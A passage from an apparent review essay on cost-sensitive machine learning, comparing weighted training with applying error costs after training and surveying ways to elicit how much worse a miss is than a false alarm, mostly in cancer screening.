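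The gains in utility were much smaller elsewhere. They were zero to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration, 0.001 for cats and less than 0.01 for the rest. This is partly because a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold. That matters to users because they experience the decisions rather than the loss. Even the pneumonia figure depends on few patients. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, so if it was equally common in the test set, only about 55 of roughly 18,000 images showed it.

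The researchers also scored the unweighted model without converting its probabilities, and it did much worse on the weighted loss than the model trained with weights. So the experiments don't support ignoring users' costs. A designer who will never adjust the outputs is better off with weighted training.

Weak incentives to learn are a less certain explanation of the results. Weighted training makes the model depend heavily on a few examples, which could make its estimates noisier. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical result, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They object that, if this explained the results, the unweighted model would do better even without conversion. That objection seems too quick. An unconverted model's outputs can contain better information about patients and still score badly, because the weighted loss penalises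 true probabilities.

In earlier work on pneumonia alone, with two classes, three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but small effect. They suspect that the harm from weighted training grows with the number of classes.

Other experiments also found that weighted training seldom helps much, but they don't show that it usually hurts. On nine real datasets from different fields, *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) found that applying costs at the decision stage was generally more effective than training with a cost-based loss or doing both. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested several kinds of cost-sensitive training, including reweighting and resampling, on data where each example has its own cost. None consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets, where the differences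 were small and went in both directions. The only clear benefit was on synthetic data. Retraining more of the network reduced costs much more than any of the weighting methods.

### Gans's separation theorem

Gans turned the argument about incentives into a theorem for two-class problems. In his model, training produces a spread of probabilities across patients. If 20% of patients are ill, a calibrated model with no information gives everyone 20%, and a perfect one gives 100% to those who are ill and 0% to the rest. Both average 20%, but a wider spread carries more information. Training widens the spread until the reduction in loss no longer justifies the difficulty of learning more. That difficulty may come from limited data, limited computing time or penalties on complex models.

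The central assumption is that extra information reduces the loss by less as the designer builds more of the users' preferences into the loss. Gans also assumes that the resulting models can be ranked by how informative they are, which isn't always true, since one model may be better at spotting high risks and another at spotting low ones. Under these assumptions, weighted training leads to a narrower spread, or at best an equal one.

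An unweighted model with costs applied afterwards is at least as good as a weighted one for every user who minimises expected cost, whatever their costs are. This result, the separation theorem, follows because more information cannot make such a user worse off, since they can always ignore it.

For example, suppose that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so patients should be treated when their risk is above 25%. An unweighted model gives half the patients a 5% risk and the other half 35%. Treating the high-risk half costs 0.5 × 0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.40 per patient. Weighted training, after someone converts the model's outputs back to true probabilities, separates the halves only as far as 16% and 24%. Neither is above 25%, so nobody gets treatment and the cost is 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 per patient. Lowering the threshold to 20% would not reliably fix this, because the weighted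 model has lost the information that would have justified treating some of these patients, and a patient known only to have a calibrated risk of 24% is better left untreated.

The theorem depends on how the designer scales the weights. Weights of 99 and 1 lead to the same ideal reports as weights of 1 and 1/99, but they make the loss 99 times larger relative to any complexity penalty. Gans shows that, for weighted log loss, the diminishing-value condition holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 1/99 satisfy it, but weights of 99 and 1, which a designer might more naturally choose, reverse the inequality at every probability, and the same reasoning would then favour weighted training.

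This is a serious limitation, because there is no single correct scale. Designers often offset a larger loss with smaller training steps, and Autor and colleagues rescaled their weights for a similar reason. In their CIFAR experiments the weights averaged 1, so the weight on the favoured class was well above 1. Gans's theorem makes their explanation more precise, but their experiments do not meet its condition.

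Gans offers a way to test the explanation on a real system. The designer calibrates the weighted and unweighted models and, for each possible cut-off, averages the amount by which patients' probabilities exceed it, counting patients below the cut-off as zero. If weighted training has narrowed the spread, the unweighted model's average will be at least as high as the weighted model's at every cut-off. If each model's average is higher at some cut-offs, narrowing can't be the whole explanation.

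### Users who cannot apply the rule

The theorem also assumes that users can turn a probability into the right decision without difficulty. Gans cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and co-authors in which radiologists given well-calibrated probabilities by an AI system often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

He therefore adds a cost of attention that rises with the amount of information in the model's output. Weighted training is then the better choice when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. It can also help when users would ignore a detailed probability but look at a simpler output.

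This is a weak case for weighted training in most products, as Gans partly acknowledges. The reversal occurs only if users must take the model's output unmodified. A designer can train an unweighted model, apply the threshold inside the software and show the doctor "treat" or "do not treat", or one of a few risk bands. The doctor then has little to process, and the model keeps its information. Both this approach and weighted training need the right cost ratio.

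### The same choice in language models

Part of Gans's argument applies directly to language models. Many systems use a classifier to estimate whether a draft answer is acceptable, and then show it, refuse, try again or pass it to a person. If a company adopts a stricter safety policy, it can change the threshold for these decisions without retraining the classifier.

Training on human feedback is a less exact parallel. It raises the probability of answers that score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is accurate and everyone wants the same thing, this improves the average answer.

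When users want different things, training a preference into the model can remove options. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a short answer or a thorough one, and the reward model scores the thorough one 0.2 higher. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.05, training raises the thorough answer's probability to 98%. Four samples from the original model would include at least one short answer 94% of the time, compared with 7% for the trained model. Gans calls this loss of options a "capability tax" and proves that it appears whenever the penalty is weak enough and the training objective and the user's objective favour different answers.

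The proof compares the trained model with an ideal system that finds the best available answer for the user's objective. Approximating this system by sampling and scoring many answers takes time and money, and requires knowing what the user wants. The comparison also holds the prompt fixed, although a user who wants a short answer can ask for one. The tax is therefore most relevant to preferences that users cannot easily state, or that the trained model does not follow when they do.

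### When a limited model should aim at the decision

The case for weighting errors after training is strongest when the model can learn good probabilities for every patient. A model that is too simple can't capture all the differences between patients, and training it with an unweighted loss may cause it to miss the ones that matter most to the decision.

Suppose three equally large groups of patients have risks of 1%, 8% and 25%, and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the treatment threshold is 5%. The model can split the patients only once, separating either the lowest-risk or the highest-risk group from the other two. Ordinary log loss is lowest if the model separates the 25% group and assigns the other two their average risk, 4.5%. The 8% group then goes untreated, and no threshold can fix this without also treating the 1% group. Log loss weighted 19 to 1 is lowest if the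 model separates the 1% group instead, and the other two groups are then treated. With 100 patients in each group, the unweighted model's errors are as bad as 9 × 19 + 75 = 246 false alarms, and the weighted model's are as bad as 1 × 19 + 92 + 75 = 186.

Here, training with the unweighted loss discards the useful information. The breast cancer model trained with an internal threshold of 2% may have benefited similarly.

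Decision-focused learning takes this idea further by training on the cost of the decisions that follow from a model's predictions. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) develops a version for problems such as planning a delivery route, where a model predicts travel times and a separate program finds the fastest route. Suppose road A will take 50 minutes and road B 54. A forecast of 53 and 52 is off by only a few minutes but sends the driver down B, which wastes 4 minutes. A forecast of 30 and 80 is badly wrong but sends the driver down A. Squared error is lower for the first forecast, but Elmachtoub and Grigas's loss is lower for the second because it counts only the minutes wasted.

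Gradient descent cannot minimize the wasted minutes directly because a small change in the forecast rarely changes the route. Accuracy poses the same problem. Elmachtoub and Grigas derived a smoother substitute called SPO+. They proved that SPO+ and squared error have the same best prediction, the average cost, if the distribution of costs is fully known, the model is unrestricted, costs vary symmetrically around their average, and a few milder conditions hold. The choice of loss therefore matters when data or models are limited, as with weighted training.

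They tested this on simulated routes across a five-by-five grid. Their models were linear, but the true relationship between the inputs and the travel times ranged from a straight line to a polynomial of degree 8. When the relationship was straight or only slightly curved, the methods did about equally well, with squared error slightly better on noisy data. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally did best. A random forest, a more flexible model trained without any information about routes, matched it only with 5,000 training examples, the most they tried. A simulated investment problem gave similar results, though the relationship had to be more strongly curved before SPO+ did better than the other methods.

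*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) works out the theory behind this pattern. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true probabilities exactly. With a well-specified model and plenty of data, fitting the probabilities first and optimising afterwards gives better decisions than training on decision costs, because maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, makes the most efficient use of the data. If the model is misspecified, training on decision costs gives better decisions.

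Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, show that the better method depends on how large the model's misfit is compared with the random error from having limited data. Real models are almost never exactly right, but fitting first still works better when the misfit is much smaller than the random error. Decision-focused learning works better when the misfit is much larger. When the two are about equal, either method may do better, because fitting first gives less variable decisions and decision-focused learning gives less biased ones. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a misfit that is harmless with 1,000 examples can become the main source of error with a million, unless the designer uses the extra data to train a more flexible model.

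Predicting quantities separately and then combining them can also fail when a decision's cost depends on several of them at once, which is the case *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* studies. Suppose that on half of all days ten passengers wait one minute each, and on the other half one passenger waits ten minutes. The total wait is always 10 passenger-minutes, but multiplying the average number of passengers by the average wait gives 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30. Predicting the total wait directly avoids this error. The paper constructs cases where separate prediction is worse than decision-focused training by an arbitrarily large factor, and others where separate prediction is optimal.

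Decision-focused training can also be slow. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression* that these methods often have to solve the whole optimisation problem repeatedly during training. This can be an obstacle for a company that plans thousands of deliveries, though not for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

### Changing costs without retraining

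Costs change when a hospital adopts a better treatment or a bank changes its compensation policy. With an unweighted model, the designer only has to change the threshold. With a weighted one, the designer must either retrain it or undo the old weights, using

q = (p / w1) / (p / w1 + (1 − p) / w0)

Flattening makes it unreliable to recover true probabilities from the reports. At weights of 99 to 1, a report of 0.985 corresponds to a true probability of 40%, and a report of 0.995 to 67%, so a tiny error in the report becomes a large error in the recovered probability. With the more general utility-weighted loss, recovery may be impossible. For instance, if two labels have the same utility in every true state, their reports are always equal, and some information about the true probabilities is lost.

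An unweighted model may also work badly for some costs, as the one with three groups of patients did. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan and colleagues (2021) looked for a single model with a guarantee for many losses at once. An omnipredictor outputs probabilities that users can convert into decisions for any loss in a large family, without retraining the model. For each loss, these decisions must be almost as good as those of the best model in some comparison class, even one trained specifically for that loss. This does not require learning the true probabilities, which is usually impossible.

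Their method uses multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) describes it as requiring predictions to be unbiased within each of a large collection of overlapping groups, as well as for each predicted value. In the three-group example, the unweighted model was calibrated because it gave a risk of 4.5% to two groups whose average risk was 4.5%. But it was not multicalibrated, because only 1% of the lowest-risk group were ill. If the collection includes every group that the one-question models can separate, a multicalibrated model has to report 1%, 8% and 25%, which makes the right decision possible at any threshold.

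This result requires a model with three different outputs, while each model in the comparison class has only two. Omniprediction therefore doesn't help a designer whose model must be as simple as those in the class. The guarantee is also relative to that class, so if every model in it is poor, matching the best of them is not much use.

The original theorem covers convex, bounded losses that do not change too abruptly. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that multicalibration needs a lot of data and describes a less demanding route that combines ordinary calibration with multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction be right in each group, without checking each predicted value separately. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains that this route also extends the guarantee to nonconvex losses.

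### Which systems suit which method

For a large neural network with plenty of data, the sensible default is to train on a proper scoring rule, calibrate the probabilities and apply the costs afterwards. The case for this is stronger if several groups of users share the model, or if their costs are uncertain or likely to change. But it only works if someone applies the costs. If the software always uses a cut-off of 0.5 that nobody can change, weighted training is better than ignoring the costs.

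Weighted or decision-focused training is more useful when the model must be simple, for example because doctors need to work through it by hand, and when its users agree on a cost ratio that is unlikely to change. It is also worth trying when predictions feed into a complicated optimisation, such as a delivery schedule, and the model clearly fails to capture how the inputs affect the outcome. For learning algorithms that output only a label and no probability, resampling or weighting may be the only way to include the costs.

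*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses retraining a network's last layer, and judges each model by its error rate on the class it handles worse. Weighting helped considerably when the classes overlapped but did harm when they were easy to tell apart, and the best weight became smaller as the classes moved further apart. A designer can therefore try several weights, including a weight of 1, which means no extra weighting.

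To compare the candidates fairly, the designer should use one set of labelled cases to choose the best cut-off for each candidate and another to measure the total cost of its errors. Comparing them at 0.5 would put the unweighted model at a disadvantage unrelated to what it learned. Each candidate also needs several training runs, because many of the differences in utility that Autor and colleagues measured were no larger than the variation between runs of the same method.

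## Asking users what errors cost them

The formulas above need a cost ratio, and the obvious way to get one is to ask users how many false alarms one miss is worth. Most people know which error they mind more but struggle to say how much more. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people whether it was worse for a system to label many cancer patients as low risk or many healthy patients as high risk. All ten could answer, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse that error was.

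The question is hard partly because it leaves out the consequences of each error. A miss might delay treatment by a week or lead to a death, and a false alarm might result in a phone call or an operation. Subjects in Ali and colleagues' study said that a description of these consequences would have helped. Some people may also reply that no number of false alarms is too many, which, taken literally, would require the designer to flag everybody.

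Researchers therefore tend to ask easier questions and calculate the ratio from the answers.

### Gambles and treatment thresholds

Health researchers have long used a method called the standard gamble. They offer someone a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or worse one, then change the odds until the person has no preference. Suppose a woman must choose between a needless biopsy and a gamble that will result in either a missed cancer or no harm at all. She would take the gamble if the chance of a missed cancer were 1%, would refuse it at 3% and has no preference at 2%. To her, a missed cancer is therefore 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so her decision threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%.

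This calculation assumes that she weighs each outcome by its probability, but people often give small probabilities more weight than that. If she reacts to a 1% chance as though it were 2%, she will be undecided at 1%, and the researcher will record a ratio of 100 to 1.

Doctors may find it easier to say how sure they would have to be before treating someone. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this treatment threshold to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* describes their model, in which the threshold is 1 / (1 + benefit / harm). The benefit is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment, and the harm is what a patient without it loses by being treated. This is another form of the earlier four-cost formula.

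*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which gives two thresholds. Suppose treatment has a benefit of 9 and a harm of 1, so the threshold without a test is 10%. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of ill patients, clears 90% of healthy ones, and carries a harm of 0.1 from its risks. The doctor should then do nothing below a 2.4% probability of disease, order the test between 2.4% and 44%, and treat without testing above 44%. An interviewer therefore has to specify whether "act" means testing or treating. A doctor who would "act" at 3% may only mean that they would order a test, but the simple formula would convert that answer to a cost ratio of 32 to 1.

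A stated threshold also mixes a doctor's values with their beliefs about the treatment. A doctor who overestimates a drug's toxicity will ask for too much certainty. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* found only five articles that estimated this threshold for tuberculosis. Researchers in two studies, one in Rwanda and one covering Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda, collected intuitive thresholds and also calculated thresholds from both intuitive and published probabilities. If a doctor's intuitive threshold differs from the calculated one, an interviewer can ask whether the doctor has different values or has the facts wrong.

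### How many false alarms people accept

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, one of many public surveys about cancer screening, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) asked 479 American women by post how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved. Of these, 63% would tolerate 500 or more, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The researchers estimated the real figure at between 30 and 200. At the false positive rates they assumed, 10,000 false positives per life saved would mean screening 25,000 to 50,000 women for ten years to save one of them.

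These answers are not cost ratios, because not every missed cancer is fatal. The women also probably had not thought through the figure of 10,000. Most of them (62%) did not want to consider false positives when deciding about screening, and they may have given a huge number to express that.

Schwartz and colleagues also asked about treatment for ductal carcinoma in situ, an abnormality in the breast that may never become invasive. 42% of the women would choose treatment if it had a 1% chance of becoming invasive, and 78% would if the chance were 33%. No single cost ratio could represent all the women, because about four in ten had a threshold of 1% or lower, which implies a ratio of at least 99 to 1, and about two in ten had a threshold above 33%, which implies a ratio below about 2 to 1.

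In a discrete-choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical options instead of naming a price, and researchers fit a statistical model to find the weights that best explain the choices. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, gave 250 women 12 choices, each between two tests and no screening. The tests differed in the numbers of deaths, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosed cancers, which are cancers that would never have caused harm. To avoid one death, the women would accept 205 more false positives or 2.59 more false negatives. Dividing 205 by 2.59 implies that they considered one false negative about as bad as 79 false positives.

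The survey listed deaths separately, so that ratio covers only the other harms of a miss, such as false reassurance. If one in five misses led to a death, the average miss would be as bad as 79 + 205 / 5 = 120 false alarms.

In a larger British experiment, reported in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 people about screening for an unnamed cancer. The respondents' weights imply a much lower ratio, with one miss as bad as roughly 10 false alarms, again without counting deaths.

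The ranges of error counts shown to participants may explain part of the gap. Hall and colleagues' tests had up to 4,000 false positives and 20 false negatives per 10,000 people, a ratio of 200 to 1. Dennison and colleagues' programmes had up to 500 false positives and 50 false negatives per 1,000 people, a ratio of 10 to 1. Participants who ignored the actual numbers and treated the worst level of each error as equally bad would have produced ratios of 200 and 10. The British result is close to 10, but Hall and colleagues' 79 is well below 200. The surveys also differed in the type of cancer, the participants and the explanations they gave, so this comparison can't establish whether the ranges affected the results. A designer could find out by showing different ranges to different participants.

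The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care* compared GPs with the public in England. If the number of people who actually have cancer among every 1,000 with a negative result rose from 1 to 40, the public would want the share of positive results that are correct to rise by 12.5 percentage points to compensate, and GPs would want a rise of 32.4 points. GPs therefore gave misses more weight relative to false alarms than the public did. A hospital that asks its doctors how to weigh the two errors may get an answer that patients don't share.

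### Finding a threshold by comparing results

Researchers can ask users to compare complete sets of results instead of asking about separate errors. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) developed a method in which the user repeatedly chooses between two confusion matrices. Each round of answers determines which matrices the user sees next. They call this metric elicitation because it recovers the metric, or scoring formula, by which the user judges classifiers.

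In the simplest version, the user's metric is linear and gives each true negative a weight of a and each true positive a weight of 1 − a. The numbers of true negatives and true positives determine the rest of the matrix because the share of patients who are ill is fixed. A miss therefore costs the user 1 − a, and a false alarm costs a. By the earlier formula, a is also the user's decision threshold, and their cost ratio is (1 − a) / a.

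Finding the threshold whose results the user likes best is enough to recover the metric. As the threshold rises toward that point, the results improve because the system stops flagging patients the user would rather leave alone. Past it, the system also stops flagging patients the user would want to flag, so the results get worse. The score has a single peak, so a search can find it by repeatedly discarding half of the range.

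Suppose 1,600 patients have risks spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a model predicts each risk correctly. A user considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold is 20%, but they can't state either number. The search starts with five equally spaced thresholds. The user never sees the last column of this table.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost to this user |
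|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 25% | 50 | 450 | 650 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 450 | 50 | 1,850 |
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 3,200 |

The user makes four comparisons, one for each pair of neighbouring rows. They prefer 25% to 0% and to 50%, so the peak must be below 50%, and the search discards the upper half. It then places five thresholds between 0% and 50% and repeats the process. If the user prefers the middle threshold to its neighbours, the search keeps the middle half of the range.

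| Round | Range searched | Best of the five thresholds | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 25% | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 0% to 50% | 25% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% to 37.5% | 18.8% | 12.5% to 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% to 25% | 18.8% | 15.6% to 21.9% |
| 5 | 15.6% to 21.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% to 21.9% |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops once the range is narrower than 5 percentage points. This takes 20 comparisons and leaves a midpoint of 20.3%, which gives a cost ratio of 3.9 to 1. Each further halving of the range takes four more comparisons. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the precision, and that no method based on such comparisons can improve on this rate.

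They also prove that the method tolerates some noise in the answers, and the example suggests why. In the last round, the user chooses between 28 misses with 528 false alarms and 33 misses with 508 false alarms. The second option's 5 extra misses and 20 fewer false alarms match exactly the rate at which this user trades them, so the user is about equally likely to choose either option. If they chose the first, the search would end at 18.8% and a ratio of 4.3 to 1, which is hardly worse. A mistake in the first round could do much more damage, because the search never returns to a range it has discarded.

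### The first user study

Ali and colleagues built a website for this search and tried it with ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning. The task was cancer diagnosis. The researchers trained a simple model on half of a standard breast cancer dataset of 699 samples and calculated its results on the other half at many thresholds. Subjects saw pairs of confusion matrices as flow charts and bar charts, scaled to 100 patients, and chose the system they preferred. After the search, they answered fifteen more questions about random pairs without being told that anything had changed. The researchers counted how often the recovered metric predicted these answers.

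| Weight on true negatives | Subjects | Cost ratio, miss to false alarm | Agreement on the fifteen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 31 to 1 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 3 | 7 to 1 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 3 | 6.1 to 1 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 87% |

The highest ratio is much less precise than the others. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search can only return multiples of 1/64, so the lowest possible weight is 0.016, or 63 to 1. The two subjects at 31 to 1 were one step above that limit, and their final range covered ratios from about 20 to 63, while the range for the subject at 1.8 to 1 covered only about 1.7 to 1.9. A tolerance of 0.05 is therefore too coarse for screening, where a ratio of 79 to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1.25%. Distinguishing 50 to 1 from 100 to 1 means separating thresholds of about 2% and 1%, which takes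 at least two more rounds.

High agreement on random pairs of thresholds is weak evidence that the recovered ratio is right, because users with very different ratios would agree on most of them. In the example with evenly spread risks, users with ratios of 1.8 to 1 and 6.1 to 1 would agree on 78% of random pairs. Users with ratios of 6.1 to 1 and 31 to 1 would agree on 96%, so fifteen random questions would usually contain at most one on which they differed. The real data had a different spread of risks, so these percentages don't apply to it exactly, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison. Pairs of thresholds close to the recovered threshold would test the ratio better.

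The subjects did agree that comparing matrices was easier than stating a ratio. Ali and colleagues suggest also asking future users to guess the ratio directly, then checking which method better predicts their later choices. No one has yet done this, so a rough guess might do nearly as well as twenty comparisons.

Learning more preferences takes more questions. Hiranandani's later thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), extended the method to problems with several classes and to metrics that penalise unequal treatment of different groups. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added features of the model itself, such as its price or response time. They search separately for the value of each feature relative to accuracy on the first class. This took 120 comparisons with two classes and two extra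 features, and 200 with three classes and three features.

A program that always answered correctly made those comparisons, and few people would be willing to make 200 of them. Half of the comparisons came from using a fine tolerance of 0.001. At Ali and colleagues' tolerance of 0.05, the same searches would take 60 and 100 comparisons. The method also requires knowing the trade-off between accuracy and each feature, such as how much accuracy a model loses when it has to answer faster. Bhateja and colleagues chose a convenient curve for this trade-off, but a real company may have only three or four models to compare.

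### Asking whether a system is good enough

Users may find it more natural to say whether they would accept a system. Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015), in *How Good is 85%?*, designed a survey that describes a product and then gives sixteen versions of its results, such as an electricity monitor that recognises 8 out of 10 uses of a clothes dryer and reports 2 more that never happened. Participants rate how acceptable each version is. The researchers use the ratings to estimate how much weight people put on precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of real events the system catches).

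One group of 24 people rated two burglar alarms that differed only in what they did when they detected a stranger. The weight on precision was 0.42 when the alarm texted the owner and 0.53 when it called the police, which makes a false alarm more of a nuisance.

A short calculation converts these weights into cost ratios. In Kay and colleagues' best-fitting model, acceptability depends on precision raised to the power of its weight α, times recall raised to the power of 1 − α. Flagging one more case improves this score if the case's probability of being genuine is above α × precision. At a precision of 80%, this threshold is 0.42 × 0.8 = 34% for the text message alarm, so a miss counts as much as about 2.0 false alarms. For the police alarm, the threshold is 42% and the ratio is about 1.4. At a precision of 50%, the ratios would be 3.8 and 2.8. As with the F1 score, the implied ratio depends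 on how good the system already is, so the survey is better suited to choosing between designs than to setting a threshold.

Broader questions about accuracy are even less useful for calculating error costs. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports an online survey from September 2024. Among the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% called accurate AI tools "extremely important" at work and 8.8% in their personal lives. Including those who answered "very important", the figures were 67.0% and 32.9%. The survey did not define "accuracy" or distinguish between types of error. Still, the results suggest that designers of a chatbot that people use both for work and at home should not assign each person a single error cost.

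Of the same respondents, 34.1% said their personal lives would suffer significantly if the tools were unavailable, compared with 15.3% who said this about their work. So people who care less about errors in one setting may still care more about getting an answer there, and a designer has to ask separately how much errors matter and how much getting an answer matters.

### When the wording changes the answer

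People often choose differently when researchers describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. A test that finds 40 cancers out of 100 also misses 60, and it sounds worse when described the second way. A confusion matrix contains both numbers, but the choice of denominator can still affect how serious the errors seem. Model B in the first example missed 40 ill patients out of 1,000 screened, which is 4% of everyone screened but 80% of those who were ill. Ali and colleagues showed subjects results out of all patients, and some also asked for the percentages among the ill and among the healthy.

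The period over which risks are stated matters too. Schwartz and colleagues cite an estimate that a 60-year-old woman who has a mammogram every year for ten years has a 50% chance of at least one false positive. If the risk were the same and independent each year, the chance would be about 7% per mammogram. Dennison and colleagues point out that screening leaflets tend to give long-term benefits but short-term harms, which makes screening look better. Their own study gave both over a lifetime of screening, so some participants may have found the harms surprisingly large.

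A designer can respond to this objection by asking the question in more than one way and treating the disagreement between answers as uncertainty about the ratio. If two wordings give 10 to 1 and 20 to 1, the difference matters only for patients with a risk between 4.8% and 9.1%. If they give 2 to 1 and 100 to 1, it matters for nearly everyone who is hard to classify, and the designer still doesn't know what ratio to use.

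### Preferences that form during the survey

A more serious worry is that many people have no cost ratio until somebody asks for one. In Schwartz and colleagues' survey, only 6% of the women had heard of ductal carcinoma in situ. After reading a paragraph about it, 60% wanted to take it into account when deciding about screening, so the weight they gave it must have come largely from that paragraph.

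Explanations don't always work, either. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review of earlier studies, describes a survey of 803 people in the Netherlands and Australia. Between 50% and 57% said they would always take part in screening, even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided. Only 33% could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis. In Dennison and colleagues' experiment, 80% of one sample and 63% of the other found the choices difficult. About two thirds of participants belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it had harms and no benefits. An average cost ratio for the whole sample is hard to interpret when most participants barely weighed harms against benefits.

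One reply is that a new preference can still be worth following. Someone who learns about overdiagnosis and decides it matters is in a better position to judge than someone who has never heard of it. But the preference should at least be consistent. Hall and colleagues included a choice in which one test was clearly inferior, and 12 of the 250 women chose that test. Excluding them did not significantly change the results. This check identifies people who aren't paying attention, but it doesn't show whether the others would give the same ratio next month or with a different range of numbers.

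An interview may do better than a form, because the interviewer can explain a term, ask for reasons and return to answers that conflict. A person who says false alarms don't matter may assume that one would lead to a phone call, when it would lead to surgery. A language model could interview every user this way at little cost. But it would also choose the wording and examples, which could influence the answers, so the designer would still have to check the resulting ratio against choices the model had not discussed with the user.

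### Errors people have only read about

Most survey participants are judging errors they have never experienced. People tend to give a rare event more weight when they learn about it from a description than when they learn from experience, because many people never experience the event. A user who has read about a missed cancer may therefore give a very different ratio from a user who has had a year of false alarms.

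Schwartz and colleagues could check this for false positives, because 76 of the women had had a breast biopsy that found no cancer. These women answered much like the others, with 39% willing to tolerate 10,000 or more false positives per life saved. This counts against the idea that the other women were tolerant only because they didn't know what a false positive was like. The researchers could not make the same check for misses, because they had excluded women with a history of breast cancer.

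People can also be harmed by false alarms they say they tolerate. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes European studies in which women with a false positive had worse psychological and social outcomes than women with a negative result, even three years later. An American study found only a temporary rise in anxiety. A cost ratio based on stated tolerance could leave out this harm.

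What people choose in a survey may also differ from what they do. Dennison and colleagues' model, based only on benefits and harms, predicted that 9% to 50% of people would take up breast screening, but actual uptake in England is about 70%. For bowel screening, it predicted 78% to 87%, and actual uptake is 72%. The gap doesn't prove that the stated weights were wrong, because attendance also depends on things the survey left out, such as people's attitudes to the health service.

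When users already have a similar product, a designer can also ask about that product and use the difference to correct their answers about the hypothetical one. Kay and colleagues tried this with 22 people and the weather forecasts they used in Seattle. At the same level of accuracy, people rated their real forecasts as more acceptable than the imaginary ones, and their ratings of the real forecasts varied less with accuracy. After correcting for these differences, the researchers predicted people's ratings of their real forecasts with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Guessing the middle rating for everyone would have given an average error of 1.09 points, so the survey improved the predictions only slightly.

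## Inferring error costs from what people do

Doctors weigh misses against false alarms, usually without putting a number on either. An observer who knows how likely each error was can infer from their decisions how much worse they consider one error than the other. This method relies on decisions with real consequences rather than answers to hypothetical questions. But the observer also has to know what the doctors believed, and the method gives wrong results when people act against their own preferences.

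### From decisions back to costs

Decision theory normally starts with the costs and looks for the best rule. Swartz, Cox and colleagues, in *Inverse decision theory*, started instead with a rule for cervical cancer screening and looked for the costs that would make it the best. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how well this can work for yes-or-no decisions. As in metric elicitation, they scaled the costs of a false positive and a false negative to add up to 1, so the cost of a false positive, c, is also the decision threshold.

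Consider a doctor who treats a patient with a 12% risk of a heart attack but not one with an 8% risk. The doctor's threshold must be between the two. At 12% the cost ratio would be 0.88 / 0.12 = 7.3, and at 8% it would be 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5, so this doctor considers a miss between about 7 and 11.5 times as bad as needless treatment. Further decisions by the same doctor can narrow the range:

| Patient's risk | Decision | Implied cost ratio, miss to false alarm |
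|---|---|---|
| 60% | Treat | Above 0.67 |
| 12% | Treat | Above 7.3 |
| 10.5% | Treat | Above 8.5 |
| 9.5% | Don't treat | Below 9.5 |
| 8% | Don't treat | Below 11.5 |
| 0.5% | Don't treat | Below 199 |

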